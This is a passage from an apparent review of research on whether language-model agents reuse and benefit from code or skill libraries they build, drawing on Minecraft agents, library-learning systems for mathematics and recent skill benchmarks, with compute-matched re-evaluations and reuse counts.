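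The agent could query the model up to 30 times for each smaller goal, and the game ended after 10 minutes, so a plan that was merely quicker would count as more successful. Some of the gain may therefore be in speed, as it was for Voyager in the new world.

### Recall and transfer

The two experiments test different uses of stored skills. Ghost in the Minecraft had practised each smaller goal before the diamond test began, so its memory should have held a plan for every step. The test measured whether a stored plan helps the agent reach the same goal again in another game.

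Transfer would mean that what the agent learned for one goal helps it with a different one, as a plan for iron ore might help it find gold ore for the first time. The memory has no obvious way to do this, because it looks up plans by goal. Zhu and colleagues argue that readable memory can be applied directly to many similar tasks, but the diamond ablation does not test this claim.

Limited transfer occurs when the agent combines known goals in a new way. The tree of goals breaks a bucket down into familiar items such as iron ore, so an agent that has never made a bucket can still recall the iron ore plan it used for a pickaxe. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent obtained all 262 items on their list at least once, with success rates from 100% for many simple items down to 0.5% for rabbit stew. They did not repeat this test without the memory, so its contribution to these results is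 unknown.

Voyager's four tasks in the new world come closer to testing transfer. The item required in each task was new, and GPT-4 had to select and adapt programs it had written for other purposes. This may be why the library changed the number of rounds more than the number of successes. GPT-4 still had to write some new code for each task, and it usually succeeded even when it had to write all the code.

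### A library that people wrote

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its Minecraft agent a ready-made library of 40 primitives and 183 larger skills, some of which came from Voyager. The larger skills check their requirements and call one another to meet them. If the agent has no iron pickaxe, for example, mineDiamond first calls craftIronPickaxe, which checks its own requirements in the same way. The model doesn't have to plan these steps.

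Liu and colleagues tested the library on five basic tasks, with 120 runs of each. The agent had a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of runs, within 10 minutes in 92.5% and within 15 minutes in all of them. Ghost in the Minecraft reached 67.5% in 10 minutes, but under different game settings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A diamond was the hardest item in Voyager's tool test, and here an agent can get one almost entirely by running ready-made code. This shows how much a code library can hold, but not that an agent could have written that library itself.

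Removing the library reduced this agent's performance far more than Voyager's. This agent's model has eight billion parameters and largely failed to write code that ran, whereas Voyager's model, GPT-4, could usually write replacements for the missing programs. A library therefore seems to matter more when the model is worse at programming, so an ablation result from one model may not hold for another.

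Even with the same library, agents with different models performed very differently. Liu and colleagues set eight farming and gathering tasks, such as shearing a sheep and milking a cow, that no single skill could complete. Each model had five attempts at each task. Added together, the results are:

| Model using the library | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 |
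| Llama 3 8B, after training on Minecraft questions | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, after the same training | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 36 |

The training used 390,000 questions and answers based on a Minecraft wiki. In another set of 13 tasks, mostly fights with monsters, the training raised the smaller Llama model's successes from 43 to 72 out of 104. The library was the same before and after, so the improvement comes from the weights. Even with a good library, the model has to choose skills, put them in order and respond when something goes wrong.

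### Storing skills and repairing them

In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) reran Voyager six times with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model. Voyager took 34 rounds on average to reach iron tools and reached diamond tools in two runs. This is no clear improvement on the original system with GPT-4, so diamond tools were still hard to reach with the newer model.

Their own agent also writes and stores programs, but it keeps changing them. If a task fails, the model checks which of the functions that ran could have caused the failure, starting with the main program and working down to the functions it called, and then repairs the faulty ones. The agent changes a skill less often once that skill has proved reliable. With GPT-5-mini, the agent reached diamond tools in all six runs, after 35 rounds on average.

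Without the repair step, the same agent reached iron tools in 25 rounds, about as fast as with it, but never got a diamond tool in three runs. If repair made no difference, the chance that all three failures among these nine runs would fall in the group without it is one in 84. This is much stronger evidence than Voyager's one success against none. But because both versions had a library, it supports only the narrower claim that correcting the stored skills helped at the diamond level, where storing them was not enough.

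With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker open model, Shi and colleagues' agent again reached diamond tools in all six runs, while Voyager did so in one of six. They also tested ADAM, which learns when to use 47 human-written skills but does not change their code. ADAM reached diamond tools in all three runs with GPT-5-mini but never got past stone tools with the weaker model. As with Odyssey, good stored skills did not make up for a model that couldn't work out how to use them.

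Shi and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 tidy up 58 skills from a Voyager library. It left 38 unchanged and turned the other 20 into short wrappers around seven general functions. About a third of the skills were special cases of a few procedures, just as smelting five pieces of iron is a special case of smelting. Voyager with the tidied library succeeded on 69% of a fixed series of tasks, compared with 85% for Shi and colleagues' agent, so tidying the code once did not match repairing it during play.

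### A game with simpler primitives

The closest thing to a test of Voyager without its powerful primitives comes from Crafter, a simpler survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each primitive in Crafter advances the game by a single step, such as one move north or one blow at whatever is in front of the character, and none finishes a whole fight as killMob does. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Voyager in Crafter with an agent that had only the primitives, using GPT-5.4-mini for both. Voyager's library helped when there were few zombies, but the benefit disappeared as zombies became more common.

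Huang and colleagues tested Voyager under difficult conditions. It could not retry a task from the same position or keep its inventory after death, and it stopped learning once its library grew too large for the model's prompt. Their own agent, SpeedRunner, which edits and deletes stored functions as well as adding them, beat the primitives alone at every level of danger. A code library can therefore improve results even when the primitives do very little, but every agent in the main comparison unlocked less than 30% of the game's 22 achievements on average.

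Huang and colleagues also measured how much the agent used stored functions instead of the model, which an ablation does not show. With Gemini 3 Flash, SpeedRunner made 94% fewer calls to the model in Crafter by the end of training, because stored functions selected most of its actions. But it scored lower than an agent that kept written notes and still used the model to select actions. Huang and colleagues suggest the code had become too rigid for a game in which a zombie can appear at any moment.

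## Are stored functions used again on new tasks?

Agents do reuse stored functions when their tasks repeat the same steps. In competition mathematics, where researchers have checked most closely, agents mostly used a stored item only once or reused trivial ones. Much of the reported gain there came from extra computation.

### What a higher score can hide

The Minecraft ablations compared scores with and without a library, but a higher score with a library doesn't show that the agent reused any stored functions. The extra model calls that build the library may raise the score even without reuse, by letting the model split the current problem into parts, correct a failed attempt or try more times.

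More tries can greatly increase the share of problems solved. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct proof, each try is independent, and a program checks every proof. One try solves 10% of problems, three tries solve 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, and 15 tries solve 79%. A system that makes 15 calls and saves some of the output would score far higher than a single call, even if it never read what it saved.

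Accuracy scores can also mislead about the quality of a library. In *Library Learning Doesn’t*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) note that a weak model may fail with an excellent library, while a strong one can ignore a useless library and solve tasks from first principles. They argue that researchers should examine how a system uses its stored functions as well as how accurate it is. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) similarly criticizes research that judges skills only by how many tasks the agent solves.

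### Three systems that build libraries for mathematics

*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026; presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL) tested three systems in which a model with fixed weights writes the library.

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can verify. Its library contains lemmas, smaller proved results that longer proofs can use. One component, the prover, rewrites the English proof step by step, requests lemmas that might help, retrieves some from the library and writes the formal proof. Another, the evolver, tries to prove the requested lemmas and revises old ones to make them more useful. Isabelle must verify a lemma before it enters the library, which is a much stricter check than Voyager's requirement of one run judged successful.

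TroVE writes Python programs that answer mathematical problems and questions about tables. The model writes 15 programs for each problem: five directly, five with its library of helper functions in the prompt, and five that must define a new helper function. TroVE then selects the most common answer. It adds helper functions from successful programs to the library and periodically removes those it rarely uses.

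AgentOptimizer builds its library in advance. The model works on 20 training problems and adds, revises or deletes Python functions to improve its results. The agent then gets the finished library for 80 test problems.

Each system's original paper reported substantial gains. LEGO-Prover scored 50% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems up to Olympiad level, compared with 39.3% for its baseline. AgentOptimizer raised accuracy on precalculus problems from 53.8% to 62.5%, and TroVE gained 11 points on TabMWP, a set of questions about small tables.

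### Counting use and reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for reuse only in correct solutions, because reuse in a wrong answer can't explain a performance gain. For TroVE and AgentOptimizer, they counted calls to stored functions. For LEGO-Prover, they searched each proof for the name or text of every lemma the prover had received. They counted a lemma as directly reused only if it appeared in more than one proof.

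LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas help as examples for the model to adapt. To look for this soft reuse, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each pair of a lemma L and a proof P a soft-use score:

soft use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

Here |L| is the number of tokens (words and symbols separated by spaces) in the lemma. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 1 means every token of the lemma appears in the proof in order. Extra material in the proof doesn't lower the score, because a proof should contain more than one lemma.

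For example, take this simplified lemma of ten tokens and a proof that adapts it:

```
lemma:  for all x : x * x >= 0 holds
proof:  first for all y : y * y >= 0 so the sum is positive
```

The longest common subsequence is "for all : * >= 0", which has six tokens, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6. Renaming x to y lowered the score by 0.3, although it didn't change the mathematical meaning.

Lemmas that contribute little can also get a fairly high score, because formal proofs share a lot of standard wording. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to prove that

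(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) … (2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸

A score around 0.7 is weak evidence that a retrieved lemma helped. One lemma stated that k¹² = (k⁶)² and scored 0.695, though the model's proof used neither that result nor the techniques that prove it. A lemma about a function that doesn't occur in the problem scored 0.378. A lemma that gives the product for any number of such factors scored 0.96, and the model copied it almost exactly.

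### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

The product lemma shows why the library was so rarely used again. The lemma is more general than the problem, which has seven factors, but few other problems involve this product.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran LEGO-Prover with five models, three times each. The table counts the lemmas that the prover received in its successful attempts.

| Model | Lemmas received | Name appears in a correct proof | Name appears in more than one |
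|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |

The models used 346 of the 1,583 lemmas by name, about 22%, but only four in more than one proof. The one lemma that Llama copied word for word into a second proof states that aᵐⁿ = (aᵐ)ⁿ, which is useful in many problems. The only lemma whose name appeared in more than two proofs amounts to 5x + 4 = 5x + 4. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that in GPT-4o-mini's single case of reuse, the lemma's name was in a faulty step, which LEGO-Prover's hand-written correction rules then replaced.

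Soft reuse was just as rare. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, almost no solved problems adapted a lemma that was also adapted for another problem. The k¹² lemma nearly reached that threshold without contributing anything. At the threshold where reuse fell to zero, 30% to 40% of solved problems still showed use of a lemma. The researchers also used embeddings to compare the texts by meaning, and found that a typical lemma was close to one proof and much less close to the next.

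The 2024 study examined logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released from their own experiments, so its results don't come from a poor rerun of the system. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the prover in the recorded final attempts. Only one of those 1,233 appeared word for word in a second proof.

### Reuse without much benefit

TroVE did reuse its functions. On TabMWP with the model CodeLlama, the function total_cost was used in 2,716 correct attempts in a single run. With Llama 3.1, the most reused function added up a column, and others found a median or the most common value. Most of these jobs take only a line or two of ordinary Python. One function in a random sample, number_of_groups, only divides one number by another. Another, is_cube, checks whether x³ = x, so it correctly accepts 1 but wrongly rejects 8.

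On mathematical problems, TroVE often had nothing to reuse. In three runs with each of two models, it learned no functions for geometry or intermediate algebra and only one for precalculus. The 2024 study found only three successful reuses in 3,201 mathematical problems, all calls to functions that check whether a number is prime or square. The later counts are higher partly because they cover three runs and include every correct attempt made with the library, even those that did not decide the final answer.

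AgentOptimizer provides the strongest evidence of reuse. With GPT-4o, its 148 correct precalculus solutions used functions from the training stage 89 times. But many of these functions were very general, with names like solve_math_problem, and mostly passed an expression to SymPy, an existing algebra package. The baseline agent could run Python and write such calls itself.

With GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer solved 64.2% of geometry problems, and the same agent without a library solved 66.3%. On precalculus, the scores were 61.7% and 63.3%. With GPT-4o-mini, the two versions tied on both topics, and the agent without a library did slightly better on three others. An agent can therefore reuse stored functions directly on new tasks without becoming more accurate. AgentOptimizer's reported gain may have been partly chance, because a score near 60% on 80 test problems has a standard error of more than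 five points.

### Equal computing budgets

To compare the systems at equal compute (compute matching), Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted the tokens the model read and wrote, weighted by price for commercial models. LEGO-Prover used 6 to 14 times as much compute per attempt as its baseline, largely because its evolver runs alongside the prover. TroVE used about three times as much as its baseline, and AgentOptimizer five to eight times. Even excluding its training stage, AgentOptimizer typically used 17% to 40% more compute than its baseline, because the model has to read the library.

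LEGO-Prover's baseline is Draft-Sketch-Prove, which translates the English proof without a library. The last column gives LEGO-Prover's results with fewer attempts, to match the baseline's compute.

| Model | LEGO-Prover, uncorrected | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.3% |
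| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 8.2% | 15.7% |

For the first three models, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears or reverses. Cutting LEGO-Prover's attempts might be unfair if a library needs time to grow, so the researchers also tried giving Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. Draft-Sketch-Prove then generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, except with Llama.

In TroVE's original evaluation, the baseline made five direct attempts at each problem, while TroVE made 15. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave both systems 15 attempts. The baseline then solved 24% of MATH, a large set of competition problems, and TroVE solved 22%. TroVE's developers had reported 12% for the baseline.

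They also found a mistake in TroVE's voting that had lowered its score. The software chose a winner from each group of five programs and then voted among the three winners. A correct answer could get two votes in each group and lose each time to a different wrong answer with three. It would then have six of the 15 votes, more than any other answer, but never reach the final vote. Counting all 15 votes together raised TroVE's score to 25%, one point above the baseline, which is not a significant difference.

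The 2026 study extended the comparison to ten groups of problems, seven in mathematics and three involving tables. With Llama 3.1, direct attempts beat TroVE in nine groups. With CodeLlama, TroVE led in four, with its largest lead in precalculus (20.4% to 15.4%). But CodeLlama never reused a stored function in precalculus, so the library can't explain that lead. A more likely reason is that TroVE's three kinds of prompt produce more varied answers. In Sesterhenn and colleagues' experiment, TroVE gave 4.8 different answers per precalculus problem, compared with 3.4 for repeated direct attempts.

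### A test that blocks sharing

LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 is an exception because it beat Draft-Sketch-Prove even with equal compute. Unequal compute accounts for more than half of the original gap between them.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library to test whether reuse explains the rest. LEGO-Prover could still request, prove and refine lemmas for that problem, with the same computing budget, but it couldn't use lemmas from other problems. It solved 30.9% of problems this way and 29.0% with the shared library, a difference within the variation between runs. If lemmas from earlier problems had been helping, the score should have dropped. The researchers suggest that Llama may be better at refining a proof than at writing one from scratch, though they didn't test this.

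This ablation tests reuse better than removing the whole library does, because it keeps the prompts, the extra attempts and the lemmas, and removes only the chance to reuse a lemma. The 2024 study had tried the same idea with GPT-4o-mini on 12 problems, and the version without sharing solved only one fewer.

### How far the negative results reach

To save money, the researchers ran three of the five LEGO-Prover models on only part of the 244-problem test set. They used 10% of it, about 24 problems, for o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, so the four-point difference between the o3-mini scores at equal compute amounts to about one problem. However, the near absence of lemma reuse doesn't depend on small differences in accuracy. All the models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than today's best.

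Competition mathematics may also offer little to reuse. After reading through the MATH problems, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that they were too varied, and that standard Python packages already covered what they had in common. A system can't show reuse on tasks that don't call for it, but researchers can separately measure how often tasks do. In the five fields covered by *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), an average of 69.5% of tasks after the first needed at least one core skill from an earlier task, though an agent may still fail to reuse that skill.

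Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that common tests can make library learning with language models appear to work when it doesn't, though they don't claim that it can never work. Another of their examples is DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own Python functions and achieved top results on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Its developers reported little direct reuse of these functions. They also gave every system 20 steps without accounting for how much compute each step used, so extra compute could again explain the result.

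Some later experiments suggest that the effect is real. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) compares its system, EvoLib, with methods that only use more compute on each problem. EvoLib outperformed them across the range of compute budgets, although scoring its work and maintaining the library took one or two extra model calls per round.

Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, tested whether the content of a library matters. Their agent stores recurring procedures as text and carries out each one in a separate model call. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 78.4% on new reasoning problems of five kinds, such as murder mysteries and meeting planning. When they replaced the stored procedures with a generic instruction but kept the separate calls, the average fell to 67.7%, about the same as for an agent with no library, so the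 gain came from the procedures themselves. The procedures worked less well as code. In the main comparison, the agent averaged 77.7% with the text procedures and 69.8% with the same procedures rewritten as Python tools.

A code library can make recent models' programs simpler without making them correct more often. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write libraries for three cheaper models to use on 242 programming problems. The cheaper models passed 84% to 87% of tests, depending on the library, and 86.4% without one. Their programs scored 46.3 for simplicity without a library and 64.5 with the best one, written by Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale where 100 matches an expert's solution. The average cost of solving a problem rose from about 10 cents to 17 cents.

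These models had explicit instructions to rely on the library, yet they often rebuilt what it already contained. Orlanski and colleagues examined 13,562 lines of rebuilt code in 180 of the solutions and found that 41% repeated something the library provided but had hidden or broken. A useful function can therefore go unused because the model doesn't find it or can't make it work for the task.

### Tasks where reuse should pay

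*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 126 tasks in which an agent repeats the same steps for several items. For example, it might have to compile an encyclopedia entry for each of several dog breeds, looking up the same details each time. Easy tasks involve three items with three tool calls each, and hard ones involve five items with five calls each. The agent can save a series of calls as a code skill and run it again with different inputs. The software rejects a skill if its code is invalid or if more than half of its output is empty, zero or unknown.

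Agents ran each saved skill 3.2 to 4.8 times on average, depending on the model. The token figures for the five models below cover only tasks that the agent completed both with and without skills.

| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 90% | −79% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% | 96% | −71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 92% | −54% |
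| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44% | 44% | −42% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 93% | 94% | −11% |

Unlike LEGO-Prover's library, this one reduced compute, mostly without lowering success. But the reuse counts include repeated runs within one task, such as one run for each dog breed, which wouldn't count as direct reuse on a new task. The savings also come partly from using code at all, because a skill passes intermediate results along inside a program, while an agent making separate tool calls has to read and copy them each time. An agent that wrote a temporary script without storing it might save many of the same tokens.

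The transfer test by Chen and colleagues measures reuse on new tasks more directly. They took skills that agents had saved on easy tasks and supplied them, unchanged, for hard tasks of the same type. Gemini's successes rose from 16 to 19 out of 21, and it used 41% fewer tokens. Claude's rose from 20 to 21, with 19% fewer tokens. These token figures exclude the tokens used to create the skills. Nearly every run of a transferred skill worked. This is good evidence of direct reuse between similar tasks, though not between different types of task.

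The quality of the skills mattered more than which model used them. On eight hard tasks, skills written by Claude cut token use by 54% to 81% across four models. The effect of skills written by MiniMax ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase.

Letting skills call other skills, as Voyager's do, generally made results worse. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, while Claude's stayed at 96% but it used over 50% more tokens. In one failure, a basic skill returned no temperament for a rare dog breed. The skill that called it crashed on the missing value, so the skill above that one failed to compile the encyclopedia.

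Tasks repeat even more often in phone apps. *SkillDroid* (Chen and Sun, 2026) stored successful sequences of taps and text entries, with slots for details that change. Over 150 rounds with varied instructions, the agent replayed a stored sequence 79 times without a failure and made 49% fewer model calls than an agent without memory. Many of these rounds repeated a known task in different words, so the result mainly shows that stored procedures save work on familiar tasks.

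Agents can reuse stored skills often, but showing that the skills helped takes a separate test. According to *SkillAny* (2026), a web agent with GPT-4.1 invoked retrieved skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the type of site. In *LAGO* (2026), between 78.8% and 86.4% of the procedures agents carried out came from the library. The paper warns that these figures measure retrieval and don't show that the retrieved content caused any success.

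### Choosing functions by compression

Voyager adds a program to its library after each success, before anyone can know whether another task will need it. An older approach waits until the system has solved several tasks and then keeps the functions that make all the solutions shorter. It chooses the library L that minimises

length of L + total length of all solutions written with L

Adding functions to a library makes the library longer but can shorten the programs that use it. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) expresses this trade-off in probabilities, treating shorter libraries and shorter programs as more likely.

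Suppose several Minecraft programs contain the same ten-token piece of code for placing a furnace. Turning it into a function takes 12 tokens, ten for the code and two for its name, and each call takes four.

| Programs that need the code | Total without the function | Total with the function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

The function breaks even at two programs and earns its place at three. In general, with b tokens of code, d for the name, c for each call and n programs, it pays if

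nb > b + d + nc

This can never hold when n = 1, so the rule rejects any function used in only one solution. It would reject LEGO-Prover's product lemma unless another proof also used it. Voyager, by contrast, keeps smeltFiveRawIron even if no later task requires five pieces of iron. A compressed library would favour a general smelting function, because several programs could share it.

The rule is based only on tasks the system has already solved, so it will leave out a function that has been used only once, even if it would help with many future tasks. It can also keep a function that no later task needs. If an agent expects to repeat the same task, as it might on a phone, storing the whole solution may still make sense.

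DreamCoder built a library of about 20 operations while working on 109 tasks with lists of numbers. With this library, it could find a list-sorting program of five function calls in under ten minutes. The same program written with only the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Later functions in the library build on earlier ones, so the system makes progress partly by reusing what it has stored.

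Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, combined this approach with a language model. The model writes many of the solutions, and a separate algorithm called Stitch finds the function f that minimises

length of f + total length of the solutions rewritten with f

In text-editing tasks, many solutions contained the expression "a or e or i or o or u", so Stitch made it a function. Other functions could then use it to define a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel. LILO rebuilds its library from the primitives in every round, so it can drop a function that looked useful early on.

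Stitch gives its functions names such as fn_42, and these names made the model worse at solving tasks. Grand and colleagues therefore had a model write a readable name, such as vowel_regex, and a description for each function, which helped the model use the library. Their system, LILO, solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder in all three areas they tested.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend this kind of algorithm because the models they studied did not reliably turn their own solutions into general functions. But compression methods still need to be compared with a fair baseline. Sesterhenn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Ellis in which a model given further training and repeated attempts significantly outperformed LILO.

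## Do skills that agents write for themselves improve later work?

Skills that models write from an agent's practice improve later work a little on average, but some agents do worse with them. Skills that agents write before any practice have lowered scores. The largest reported gains come from skills that a system revised and scored on the same tasks, so those gains are weak evidence of improvement on new tasks. Most of the skills in this research are folders containing a SKILL.md file, and the agents work with office files, command lines, websites and software projects.

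### How much expert skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much curated skills help agents on 87 professional tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data or building a pivot table in Excel. An automatic test passes or fails the output of each task. The study tested 18 pairings of a model with agent software, running every task three times with the skills and three times without. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to notice them. Reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a specific task.

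Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every setup improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Some of the largest gains came where the agent lacked a specialist method. On the flood task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses as standard and listed the function calls for fitting it. Gains were smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7), where models' training already covers more of the procedures. Agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because a skill prescribed a complex procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

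This is a favourable test, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and left out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead built its tasks around the skills. It paired each of 98 public skills for software work with a real code repository, and a model wrote ten requirements that each skill ought to help with. Four setups attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. In the runs with a skill, the software loaded it straight into the prompt, so the agent could not overlook it.

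With the skills, the agents' code passed 76.9% of checks on average, compared with 76.6% without them. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the 5% threshold that Han and colleagues used, about five of 98 useless skills would look significant by chance, so the six significant results together are weak evidence of real effects. Some of them do have a visible cause. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. Without it, agents in half of the runs wrote their own configuration loader instead of using Viper, which the requirements expected. A skill for asynchronous Python programs lowered the share by 17 points because agents followed its templates even where these conflicted with the task's instructions, for example by putting required files in a different place.

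In a third of the pairs, both runs passed every check, so there was nothing left for the skill to improve. A skill seems to help most when it contains a step that the model would otherwise leave out. This is hard to achieve with a self-written skill, because the model has to find a useful step that it would not have taken anyway.

### Skills written before any practice

Li and colleagues also had three setups write their own skills. In the first session, they let the agent inspect the task and its files, but told it to write skills for that type of task and not to solve it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

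| Setup | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents wrote these skills before trying the task, so they had no experience of where it would go wrong. The experiment suggests that a model gains nothing by writing down what it already knows and reading it back. It does not test a library built from practice, such as Voyager's, which stores a program only after a run has succeeded.

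Bad advice was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues audited runs in which the conditions had produced very different results. In ten of the 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unused skill should leave the score unchanged, so the audit doesn't fully explain the drop for those two setups. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and on one task, writing the skills took up the whole trial before the second session produced any output.

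When agents did use the skills, they sometimes relied on them too much. One agent used a skill that gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so this failure is less clear-cut. The clearest success, a skill for repairing an unstable web page, was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure, because the agent that wrote it had listed the exact faulty components and every element that the test would check.

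A simpler arrangement, in which the model writes skills and then solves the task in the same session, made almost no difference in *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 passed 32.0% of 85 tasks from SkillsBench this way and 30.6% without skills, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Skills drawn from practice

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested skills on tasks that the agent had not practised. They split the tasks in each of five areas into two halves. An agent attempted the first half, then the same model or a different one read the records of those runs. It listed what had led to success or failure in each run, merged the lists and wrote a single skill in the SKILL.md format. The agent then attempted the second half with the skill in its prompt. Six models practised and five wrote skills,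 giving 30 combinations in each area.

| Area | Average change in score | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulator | +0.5 points | 14 of 30 |
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 points | 4 of 30 |
| Fixing software | +2.1 points | 4 of 30 |
| Web search | +2.3 points | 10 of 30 |
| Calling tools | +2.9 points | 5 of 30 |

Scores improved in about 75% of the combinations and fell in 25%. If the skills had made no difference, roughly half would have fallen, so the skills do seem to help on average, though only by 2.3 points across the five areas. Many of the individual changes are just a point or two, so some of the apparent negative transfer (a stored skill making the agent worse at a new task) may be chance.

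A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at writing skills for it. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest score without a skill (37.2%) and gained the most from using skills (9.7 points on average). But of the five models, it wrote the least useful skills, which added 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that had scored only 25% on the same tasks, wrote the most useful ones, which added 5.9 points. In the household simulator, GPT-5.4 improved with a skill from any of the five models, while three weaker models did worse with skills on average.

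The practice runs that skills are based on also matter. Skills based only on failed runs were consistently the worst, although in the household simulator a mixture with many failures worked best. Failed attempts there often reveal which actions the simulator does not allow.

Huang and colleagues then looked for features that distinguish useful skills. Rewriting a skill as a list, a checklist or ordinary prose had no significant effect. When GPT-5.4 read two skills and tried to pick the better one, it chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs. Where the difference in benefit was at least five points, it usually chose the worse skill and was right only 15.8% of the time. In one spreadsheet example, the more useful skill included a warning that some programs do not evaluate formulas, and advice to calculate the values beforehand. The less useful one contained general advice, such as "resolve the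 contract before coding".

The researchers derived three criteria from such comparisons: a good skill describes how failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 73.8% of the pairs. That figure somewhat overstates how well the criteria work, because they came from pairs like these. In a better test, the researchers added the criteria to the instructions for writing skills, which improved results in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average.

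### Using a skill and benefiting from it

In these experiments the agent practised once and received one finished skill. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent build a library over a series of tasks. Their benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families. Tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in subject, and they get harder through the series. The agent starts each family with an empty library. After each task, the model receives the record of the run and a description of what the test found missing or wrong. It can then add, rewrite or delete files in the library.

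The table covers six of the 11 models. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the agent read or called at least one stored skill.

| Model | Success without skills | Success with a growing library | Tasks that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | 67% |
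| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7% | 24.1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 85% |

Six of the 11 models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. The average gain was 1.8 points. As with AgentOptimizer, frequent use did not mean that the library helped. GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills most often and had the largest drop. Across all 11 models, the correlation between use and gain was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

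In this setting, when a model wrote a mistaken rule into the library, the mistake often carried over to later tasks in the same family. The software applied the model's changes directly, without checking them first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models differ more in their ability to recognise and repair bad skills than in their ability to write skills.

Models with weak results also tended to collect many overlapping skills. Qwen-Coder-Next produced 5.5 skills per family, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced only about one, which it kept revising. In *ContinualSkillBench*, GPT-4o similarly built larger libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex and used its skills less often. But a small library doesn't guarantee success. In SkillFlow, GPT-5.3 Codex also kept about one skill per family.

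### Skills or simply memory?

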